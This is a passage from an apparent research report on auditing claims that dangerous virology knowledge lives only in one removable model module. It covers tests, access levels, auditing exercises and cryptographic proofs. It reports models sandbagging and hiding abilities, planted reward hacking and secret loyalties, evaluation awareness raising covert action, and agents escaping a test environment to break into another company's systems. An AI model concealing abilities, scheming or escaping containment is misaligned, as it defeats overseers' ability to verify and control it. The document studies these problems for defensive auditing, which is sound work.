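| The developer presents suppressed knowledge as removed | Exclusivity | Retrain the model on harmless text, and on some of the removed facts, then test it on the others |
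| A second copy lies outside the module | Exclusivity | Delete the module, retrain the rest and compare it with a filtered model |
| The developer chooses the tests or the retraining budget | Any of them | The auditor sets both, and draws new questions once the model is final |
| The public gets a different model, or the same one with the module on | Identity | Match the model in service, and its settings, to the audited one |
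| Later training or new tools restore the capability | Persistence | Repeat the tests after each update, with the tools that users have |

### When the developer sets the terms

A narrow definition makes a claim easy to satisfy. A developer could define virology as the contents of a few journals, put those contents in V and truthfully report that V holds them. Even a long list of dangerous facts may be too narrow, because a model can work some of them out. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025), a paper on removing knowledge to test whether models can make discoveries, summarises benchmarks in which models could often still reach a target fact after researchers removed the intermediate facts that lead to it. The auditor therefore needs to ask some questions that take several steps of reasoning.

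A developer who chooses the tests can also get a false claim past an audit. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) got a model certified at over 99% accuracy on the audit data, although it scored under 30% on fresh data. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should be able to define their own metrics and criteria instead of validating the company's. For V, auditors must also be able to set the retraining budget. Otherwise, a developer could try many budgets and report the largest one that brought nothing back, without disclosing that a slightly larger one had succeeded.

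### When the knowledge is still in the model

Honest mistakes probably come most often from suppressed knowledge, because the usual tests don't check for it. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, current evaluations mostly measure whether a model has stopped showing knowledge, and are much less informative about whether the knowledge is gone. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), fine-tuning unlearned models on 10% or 30% of the supposedly removed facts also restored much of the rest.

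The REX experiments show that a score taken on the day of the audit can be badly misleading. Jin and colleagues compared REX with gradient difference, which raises a model's loss on the unwanted text while holding it down on other text. On Gemma 4, gradient difference looked better at first because its WMDP-Bio score was lower, at 28.6% against 33.6% for REX. After the same fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the scores rose to 77.4% for gradient difference and 41.3% for REX. An auditor who saw only the first scores would have preferred gradient difference, even though fine-tuning restored nearly everything it was meant to remove.

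A second copy of the dangerous knowledge is harder to rule out. Intern-S2 still scored 64.3% after Jin and colleagues deleted the experts meant to hold its biology. A developer could truthfully report that the deletion lowered the score but omit how high it remained. Barez and colleagues add that a backup pathway can emerge after a removal, so a map of the model made beforehand may not show it. They recommend that reports state how much of the model the researchers examined and with which tools. An auditor can defend "we found no virology in the parts we examined" more easily than the stronger claim "there is no virology outside V".

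### When the audit is over

Even a perfect audit does not apply to the public model if the developer releases a different one from the one tested, or releases the same one with V left on by accident. Developers may also update the model after the audit. *Safin-1.5* (2026), which applies REX to models that are updated repeatedly, warns that each update could bring back removed knowledge. Brundage and colleagues think that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when any of those conditions is no longer met. For V, the conditions would include the exact parameters, the setting of the switch and the tools available to users. A company that added a search tool to its public model would therefore need a new test, even if it had not changed the parameters.

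### Honest error, deception and real absence

Suppose the public model scores close to guessing on virology questions, then recovers after a few steps of retraining. A developer who trusted a shallow unlearning method would produce this result, and so would one who wanted to fool the auditors. The retraining result shows that the claim is false in both cases. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* similarly notes that a failed attempt to remove dangerous capabilities can accidentally train a model to sandbag, or conceal an ability during tests. To find out whether the developer was mistaken or deceptive, an auditor would need evidence of what the developer knew, such as the results of its own tests before it made the claim.

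A true claim can also look false, because a model that lacks knowledge and a model that hides it may give identical answers. *What Lies Beyond Perception* treats this problem mathematically. Two inputs are equivalent for an agent if the agent cannot tell them apart:

s ≡ s′ exactly when P(s) = P(s′)

Here *P* is the agent's perception, which turns an input into whatever the agent then uses. The equivalences sort all inputs into groups, and an agent that distinguishes more inputs has finer groups. If the model can distinguish every pair of inputs that the evaluator can, it distinguishes enough to pass any test the evaluator can grade, as long as every input has an acceptable answer. It can also behave as though it made no finer distinctions than the evaluator does. But if the model can't distinguish two inputs that the evaluator can, it must answer both the same way, and an evaluator who tries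 both will notice.

The tests set a minimum on what the model can tell apart but no maximum, because a model able to answer a question about a virus correctly can still choose a wrong answer, while one without that ability can't reliably choose the right one. The paper concludes that behavioural tests can't establish that a model lacks an ability unless the model answers as well as it can. More insistent questioning doesn't help if the model still conceals the ability, which is another reason to retrain the model as well as question it.

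A probe of a model's internals can't distinguish between two states if it gives the same reading for both. Barez and colleagues warn that internal readings can also be made misleading. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection would detect.

### Finding a planted behaviour

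No audits of location claims have been published, so the best evidence about auditors comes from exercises in which researchers plant something in a model and ask others to find it. In an influential 2025 exercise, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how people or programs score its work), and trained it to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

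The kind of access auditors had affected the results. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that the protocol gave teams different tools and information. Sparse autoencoders could recover the hidden objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging but compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 30% and 95%. All four teams were investigating the same planted objective.

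AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent to get better statistics. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations and favouring one country's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the model not to confess in two ways, which made 56 models. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

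With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text. Without the helper, the same technique did no better than chat, partly because the agent never tried it in two-thirds of the runs when it was available.

Tools that read or altered the model's activations helped less, and only on some models:

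| How the researchers prepared the models | Chat alone | Average with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Planted with documents about the behaviour, milder training against confession | 40.2% | 46.9% |
| Planted with example conversations, milder training against confession | 33.5% | 34.4% |

When the target models had stronger training against confession, the white-box tools made the agent worse by 3.5 to 3.8 points on average. One of these tools, which steered the target model towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

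The averages don't show some clear successes. In one version of a model with planted scepticism about AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed towards AI governance. With each of two helper-based prompting tools, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16.

These figures probably understate what auditors can do now, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards and a better investigator would make better use of the same tools. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely. A second copy of virology knowledge left over from ordinary training would have arisen diffusely.

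### Do internal tools add anything?

A tool can look useful in an exercise like this even when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to separate what a tool contributes from what asking reveals. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of ten listed facts. A third of the copies learned to explain their rule honestly, a third learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation.

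An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict 90 more. These are the percentages it got right:

| Extra information | No explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| What the model said when prompted for a reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
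| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked best. When they didn't, the only internal methods that did meaningfully better than the ten decisions alone were those based on gradients. The best of these, relevance patching, estimates how much each fact contributed to the decision, and it added about four or five points.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal reading can add:

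gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

*I* is the information the reading adds about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already has from the earlier decisions, the explanation and the new input. If the reading adds none, the gain is zero, even if the tool's output looks impressive.

Their explanation for the failures matters for location claims. In one scenario, whether a fact was part of the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but no more than about 2% for the methods that didn't use gradients well. The scores from several of those methods depended mostly on which fact was being scored. Similarly, a reading that rises on virology text may only show that the text is about virology.

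The weak results probably don't reflect a lack of effort. An automated research agent spent 25 hours and about $600 trying 78 variants and improved on relevance patching by only one or two points. The benchmark is artificial, though. The rules are simple, the model is small, and the auditing agent couldn't choose which decisions to see. Letting it choose would probably have helped, since random examples often miss the parts of a rule that matter.

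### Telling hidden ability from missing ability

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the exercise closest to a location audit with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to decide which were sandbagging. Two models were sandbagging and performed well only when the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three were benign, but the red team had added harmless quirks to two of them to raise false alarms.

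The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and probe activations. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 worked answers per test. These are the probabilities of sandbagging that it assigned:

| Model | Truth | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
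| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it declared Cedar the only model fit to deploy.

Training was still the best method anyone tried. Training on a single worked answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but later analysis suggested that the team would have caught Oak and cleared Yew if it had. Training sometimes raised the scores of benign models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

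Yew's case suggests that an audit could wrongly accuse an honest developer. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked larger. The blue team had the original as a trusted reference, but the rules forbade the team to work out where the test models came from. The team saw a large model with unexpectedly low scores and concluded that its abilities were being concealed. A model that no longer has any virology knowledge would look much the same, because it would be strong for its size in every subject except virology.

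### How far these results carry over

Most of these auditors had to find out what was wrong with a model. An auditor of module V knows the subject and the location from the start, and can delete the module and measure the effect. That should make presence much easier to test.

An auditor with inside information can still miss a hidden behaviour. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when talking to users with certain views. They then tried to detect this secret loyalty with five prompting techniques, giving the auditor different amounts of information. The techniques found nothing when the auditor knew only that secret loyalties exist, or when the auditor also knew which users would trigger the behaviour. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts.

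When the auditor knew everything, an automated auditing agent brought out the behaviour in 40–50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of conversations even before its loyalty training. An auditor who had no version from before that training to compare against could easily have mistaken ordinary compliance for a planted loyalty. In a location audit, a filtered model provides the same kind of comparison.

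Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. A monitoring model that read samples of it found planted examples even when they made up a small share, although its precision fell as they became rarer. For V, this is a reason to show auditors the training text and its labels as well as the finished model.

The existing exercises help least with exclusivity. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour and every model in Pando had a hidden rule, so neither measured how reliably auditors recognise when there is nothing to find. The sandbagging exercise included three benign models. The blue team cleared none of them at first, and one after it could train them.

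Even that exercise avoided the hardest part of auditing a location claim, which is verifying that a model has lost an ability. Its rules allowed a benign model to score at most five percentage points lower on any test than the model it came from. Deleting V is supposed to cause a larger drop than that, but the organisers explain that they had no reliable way to verify such a loss and so had to assume that it might be concealment.

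An auditor of V would have some advantages over the blue team. The auditor can compare V with a filtered model of the same size to see how a model behaves when it really lacks the knowledge, which the blue team's smaller reference model could not show. The auditor can also retrain from the beginning. But the red team was prohibited from training its models to defeat internal detectors, and a dishonest developer would not follow that rule. Also, one worked answer may restore a skill that a model is withholding, but may not reveal how many separate virology facts the model still holds.

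None of this shows how often auditors catch false location claims. Measuring that would take an exercise that includes both true and false claims and penalizes auditors for false alarms as well as misses. No such exercise appears to have been published. It would also have to be fairly large. By the rule of three, auditors would need to catch about 30 false claims without a miss to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. By comparison, the final round of the sandbagging exercise had two models for auditors to catch.

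## What access would an auditor need, and what do audit proposals offer?

An auditor can't run most of the tests on module V without the developer's permission. Deleting V, putting it back and retraining the rest all require control over the parameters, and outside evaluators of commercial models have mostly had only a way to send prompts. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

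- *Black-box* access lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs.
- *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next tokens.
- *White-box* access opens the whole model, including the right to fine-tune it.
- *Outside-the-box* access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, code, settings, internal test results and details of deployment.

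With black-box access, the auditor must guess which inputs matter, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise, *de facto white-box* access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model but can't copy its parameters. For V, that would be enough to delete the module, reattach it and retrain the rest.

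The parts of the location claim differ in what they require:

| Part of the claim | Access that allows a real test |
|---|---|
| Presence | Parameters with V marked, permission to delete and reattach it, and activations that show when V is busy |
| Exclusivity | Permission to fine-tune the model without V, plus the training data, labels, code and settings for building a filtered comparison |
| Coverage | Queries to a version that doesn't refuse, plus the labels and the text they marked as general |
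| Identity | Deployment records, and a way to match the parameters and the switch setting in service to the audited ones |
| Persistence | Each updated model, notice of new tools, and logs of when V runs and for whom |

An auditor who gets only a button marked "V off" can't tell whether it removes V or turns on a filter that blocks virology questions.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether more queries or computing power could make up for poor access to a model. They trained small networks to act as auditors and varied each one's access, queries and computing power. Queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access to the hidden layers was decisive in spotting a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For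 detecting lies by large language models, access to a first hidden layer mattered most.

Goyal and colleagues varied access only up to activations, so their results don't cover fine-tuning or training data. For V, the exchange probably works for coverage, because a thousand extra questions about neighbouring dangers could find gaps that nobody would see in the parameters. It probably fails for exclusivity, because extra prompts are very unlikely to elicit password-locked knowledge.

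### Why the training record matters

In a GRAM model, the labels determine which texts V learns from, and the auxiliary spread setting determines how often the core learns from the same texts. An auditor can't read either of these off the finished parameters. Retraining the model without V would still show how much virology the core can recover, so a record of the labels and the setting might seem unnecessary.

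But the auditor needs a filtered model to compare the result with, and building one requires the developer's labels, because it has to leave out the same texts that the developer labelled as virology. The auditor also needs to see any virology that the developer mislabelled as general text, because it goes into both models and comparing them won't reveal it.

The auditor can also use the record to aim questions at the kinds of text that the labels left out. Before deciding how hard to retrain the core, the auditor should know whether the developer changed the auxiliary spread halfway through training, or tried several values and kept the one that made the best product.

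The record is still the developer's own account. An auditor can test it roughly by training a small model with the stated data, labels and settings, then checking whether that model behaves as the developer says its own small models did. A large mismatch would show that something in the record is wrong or missing, but a match would be weaker evidence because the developer could have trained the large model differently.

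### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which show readers of an audit how much it could have missed. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What it should catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; $300,000–600,000 | Prompts to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
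| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, decision records and staff interviews | Carelessness, and selective reporting of results | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
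| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Training data, surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion, and tampered hardware |

At AAL-1, auditors could confirm that the public model does badly on virology questions and that the version with V does well. They would have to take the developer's word for what happened inside the model, so a model whose virology knowledge was only suppressed would pass.

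AAL-2 auditors reproduce a sample of the company's own experiments, so they could repeat the deletion of V and check that the published score wasn't the best of twenty attempts. They also verify that the model they examine is the deployed one, which helps establish identity. But they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The main test of exclusivity requires fine-tuning, which grey-box access doesn't normally include, so the developer would have to grant it separately.

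AAL-3 is the first level at which auditors could routinely retrain the model without V. The engagement lasts for years and includes continuous automated monitoring, which suits the part of the claim about persistence. Even at this level, Brundage and colleagues assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

AAL-4 is the only level at which auditors assume the developer may be trying to cheat and aim to rule out material deception. Several independently chosen teams would work in parallel, inspect buildings at short notice and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues compare the confidence this level gives to the confidence an arms-control treaty needs.

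They write that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. In January 2026, they guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and those up to a year behind) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. On their scale, an audit of V in 2026 could support the claim if the auditor assumed the developer was honest, but it couldn't establish that the developer was honest.

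The levels combine how deeply auditors look with how much of the company they look at. A location claim partly separates the two, because V is one module in one model. A developer could let auditors delete V and retrain the rest within weeks, without giving them years of access to the whole company. The results would be fairly hard to fake, since the auditors would be working on the parameters themselves. A lying developer would do better to undermine the parts of the audit that depend on records, for example by hiding some of the labels or by running V for customers whose traffic doesn't appear in the logs.

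A narrow audit risks what Brundage and colleagues call *portfolio blindness*. Companies keep many versions of a model, including some tuned for particular customers and internal ones with wider permissions. Auditors could be right about the version they examined while another version provides virology information to people who shouldn't have it.

The framework is for models whose parameters stay private, and Brundage and colleagues say that only part of it applies to open models. If the developer publishes the model without V, anyone can retrain it, so outsiders can test much of the exclusivity claim without the developer's permission. They would still lack V, the labels and a filtered model for comparison, all of which the developer can withhold.

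### Apollo Research's proposals

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, made two proposals in 2026 that go beyond prompting a finished model. One of them, *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues mainly that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. When researchers removed reasoning about being tested from the written thoughts of OpenAI's model o3, its rate of covert action rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Some of this awareness never appears in writing. Anthropic's readings of the activations of its model Mythos Preview suggested unspoken awareness of a test in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%.

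Apollo Research therefore asks for at least the model's raw reasoning, its intermediate activations, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also proposes parity: outside evaluators should get the same kind of access the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Parity would be very useful for auditing V, because a developer that supports its claim by deleting V and retraining the core would have to let the auditor do the same.

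The other proposal concerns the training itself. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes three kinds of assessment, all meant to catch *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Apollo did not write about knowledge placement, but each kind has an obvious use for V:

| Assessment | What the assessor sees | Possible use for V |
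|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluation | Copies of the model saved during training | See whether virology collected in V steadily, or first in the core |
| Data inspection | The training data | Find virology that the labels missed |
| Process review | A log of what the developer noticed and changed during the run | Learn how often the developer adjusted the training after a bad deletion test |

The process review addresses repeated tuning against the same test, which the other two can't. If the developer runs the same deletion test after every change and keeps adjusting the model until the score looks good, the adjustments together amount to training the model to pass that test, even though each one may be reasonable. An auditor who knows that the developer went through forty such rounds would rely much more on new questions.

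Apollo Research says it intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it stands to gain if they become standard. It also says it is very uncertain about its central claim, that scheming is easier to detect during training than afterwards. The case for a training record is stronger for V than for scheming, because a location claim is partly a claim about how the developer trained the model.

### Theft, secrecy and cost

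Developers have good reasons to object to giving auditors this access. Theft is a particular concern here, because an attacker would want V and the labelled virology text. Attackers also target evaluators. In 2026, attackers stole an access key for public models from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

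Audit proposals usually bring the auditor to the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest on-site work, monitored devices, and isolated rooms or computer systems like those companies use to examine each other's books before a merger. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds accounts that expire automatically, records of every file opened, and a division of duties so that no evaluator sees everything. For V, one team could inspect the labels while another ran the retraining tests. The retrained models would themselves be dangerous, so they should never leave the developer's machines. Secure hardware might eventually let the auditor and developer work together with less trust.

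The auditor also needs to keep its tests secret from the developer, which could otherwise train the next version of the model on the questions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that prevent the company's secrets from leaking and also hide the auditor's work from the company.

Small secrets are harder to protect from an auditor than large ones. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training text, from information that fits into a sentence, such as a design choice. Limits on outgoing data protect the first kind, but little beyond a confidentiality agreement protects the second, because an auditor can remember it. The auxiliary spread is a single number, so it is the second kind. But GRAM is a published method, so a developer who uses it probably has more to protect in its data than in its design.

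The auditor may not need to read much of that data. Apollo suggests the evaluator send grading instructions to the developer, who runs them over the training data and returns the scores. For V, the auditor could send a virology classifier and get back a count for each source and the highest-scoring passages the developer had labelled as general. The auditor would also need a random sample, since the classifier might miss the same passages the developer missed. A dishonest developer could falsify the counts, so the auditor should watch the program run.

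Testing V's inputs and outputs can't replace deeper access, because a model that has lost its virology knowledge and one that hides it can give identical answers. Some companies have argued that auditors don't need deeper access. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input-output testing as an example. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

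The cost of computing is the easiest objection to answer. The 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' largest attack are 0.03% of a trillion-token training run, so retraining V's core on that much text would cost a large developer very little. Staff time is scarcer. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, so that companies don't have to negotiate each audit from scratch, and one employee to deal with the evaluators. Apollo argues that assessments of a training run needn't delay a release because they can take place during the run. Auditors could check the labels and checkpoints this way, but the deletion and retraining tests need the final model.

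### Who does the audit and who pays for it

Good access is of little use if the auditor has reasons to please the developer. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to own no direct stake in the company, people who move between companies and auditors to observe a waiting period, and audit firms to avoid depending on any one client. Other industries often cap a single client's share of a firm's annual fees at 10% or 15%, which may be hard to meet in a field with so few large developers.

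They add that payment must not depend on the findings, but consider this rule insufficient on its own, because an auditor who hopes for another contract or continued access still has a reason to be lenient. Letting companies choose their own auditors has caused trouble in other industries, so they call for progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors in ways that don't make them depend on the companies they audit.

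AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, signed by more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations. It says that these evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies and should keep full editorial control. Companies should give them the same access as highly privileged employees, and should be able to remove text from a report only temporarily and for a few reasons, such as security and privacy. Under these terms, a contractor that had helped build V could not credibly audit it.

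### A minimum request for module V

None of these proposals lists what an auditor of a location claim should ask for. Given the tests and the ways to fake them, a reasonable minimum for V would be:

1. A written claim that defines virology by topics and tasks, and states how much retraining the public model should withstand.
2. The full model on the developer's machines, with V's parameters marked, and permission to delete V, reattach it, delete other parts and record activations.
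3. Permission to fine-tune the model without V on text the auditor chooses, up to at least 300 million tokens and 10,000 steps, with several learning rates.
4. A version without V that has had no refusal training and runs without output filters.
5. The labels and the rule or classifier that produced them, plus a supervised search of everything labelled as general.
6. The training code, every GRAM setting, saved checkpoints and a log of changes made during the run.
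7. Two small models trained with the same code and labels, one with a virology module and one on filtered data, or enough computing power for the auditor to train them.
8. A way to match the parameters in service to the audited ones, the switch setting for each group of users, logs of when V ran, and notice of every update or new tool.
9. Enough time to finish these tests, and the right to publish the results along with a list of what the developer refused.

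The figures in the third request come from O'Brien and colleagues' largest attack on their filtered models. A much larger model might need different figures, so these are a starting point. A developer that didn't use GRAM would hand over the equivalent masks and settings.

Some refusals would limit the audit more than others. Without the third item, the auditor can say almost nothing about exclusivity. Without the fifth and seventh, the auditor can measure how fast virology returns but can't say how fast a model that never had it would learn it. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors, like financial auditors, should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

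### What outside evaluators received in 2026

Auditors had poor access at the start of the year. Charnock and colleagues point out that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage and colleagues cite METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees.

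Outside investigators got only limited access even after a serious incident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved.

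In September, the heads of several companies promised much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting pilot as much more restrictive.

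OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the terms offer model checkpoints, source code, training data and technical documentation, depending on what each evaluation needs. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's part, which places six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will receive training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of OpenAI's interventions during training, which is close to the fifth and sixth requests for V. But Apollo is looking for models that subvert their developers, and none of the four organisations is examining where a model stores its knowledge. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes don't mention deleting parts of a model or retraining it, although METR's "elicitation experiments" might include some retraining.

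Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access and may ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and OpenAI's safety committee will receive the uncut report.

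Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. It is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The same restriction would be a serious problem for an audit of V if the developer kept the version with V for its own staff, because the auditor could report that the public model does badly on virology but not that reattaching V brings the knowledge back.

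## What can cryptography and secure hardware prove about the claim?

When an outsider audits a model, the developer has to trust the auditor with the parameters, and the auditor has to trust that the model being audited is the one the public uses. Cryptography and secure hardware can replace part of this trust with checks. Their main use is to verify that the two models are the same, which none of the six tests does, but they can also let an auditor test parameters that stay secret.

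### Commitments

To commit to a file *m*, a developer picks a long random number *r* and publishes

c = Hash(m, r)

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated string. A developer can commit to a file *m* by publishing *c*, the hash of *m* combined with a secret random number *r*. The commitment is *hiding* if *c* reveals nothing about *m*, and *binding* if nobody can feasibly find a different file that fits the same *c*. The random number protects secrets that are easy to guess. For example, GRAM's auxiliary spread is a single number between 0 and 1, so without *r* anyone could hash 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and so on until a result matched *c*.

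A developer can also commit to a large file in pieces. It hashes each piece, then repeatedly hashes the results together in pairs until one value is left. This structure, a *Merkle tree*, lets the developer reveal one piece later, with a short list of hashes to show that the piece was in the committed file. An auditor could then see a single training document, or V, without seeing the rest.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

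A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces somebody that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a classic illustration, a colour-blind auditor holds two balls that a developer says are different colours. The auditor puts them behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The developer can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but otherwise has to guess, and would guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million tries. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the auditor that the colours differ, without revealing which ball is which colour.

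In a proof about a model, the parameters are the secret. For module V, the developer could prove a statement like this one:

- **Public:** the commitment *c*, a list *L* of the parameters that make up V, a test set *S* and a limit *t*.
- **Secret:** the parameters θ and the random number *r*.
- **Statement:** c = Hash(θ, r), and if θ′ is θ with every parameter in *L* set to zero, then score(θ′, S) ≤ t.

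Here score(θ′, S) is the share of questions in *S* that θ′ answers correctly.

If the proof checks out, the file behind *c* did produce the reported result on *S*, so the developer can't test one model and present another. A second proof, showing that the model scores well with V in place, would support the claim of presence. A third could show that deleting *L* leaves general knowledge intact, which would rule out the possibility that the deletion made the model fail at everything.

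None of this proves exclusivity, because the statement is also true of a model whose virology knowledge is only suppressed. Jin and colleagues' cleaned Qwen3.5 scored 32.4%, so it would have passed with *t* at 35%. Harmless fine-tuning then brought its score back up to 63.0%. The developer could include a retraining run in the statement and prove the score afterwards, but the proof would cover only that run. The proof also takes *S* as given, so it can't support coverage of any danger that *S* leaves out.

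Proofs like this take a lot of computation, because they add cryptographic work to every elementary step of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead at a factor of 1,000 or more, and cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving the answers to 1,000 test questions one after another would take more than ten days. Existing systems also tend to work only with whole numbers (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026, *IMMACULATE*). The developer would therefore be proving the score of a copy converted to whole numbers, and that copy might differ a little from the model on its servers.

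### Commit first, then draw the questions

A valid proof can still certify a bad model if the developer knew the questions beforehand. Luck and colleagues got a certificate this way for a model that did badly on fresh data. The commitment was binding and the proof was sound, but the proof covered only one fixed set of questions, and the auditor wanted to know how the model would do on all the others.

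They then examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six are vulnerable if the auditor uses a public test set, an option their designers had considered. Knowing a small part of the audit data was sometimes enough to make the trick work, and standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not detect it. Most of the experiments used decision trees, which are far simpler than language models, and the tests on neural networks were preliminary. But the weakness comes from the order of events, so a larger model gives no obvious protection.

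Their remedy is to make the test data independent of both the model and its training data:

1. The developer commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws fresh questions at random from a large pool.
3. The developer proves, in zero knowledge, how the committed model does on them.

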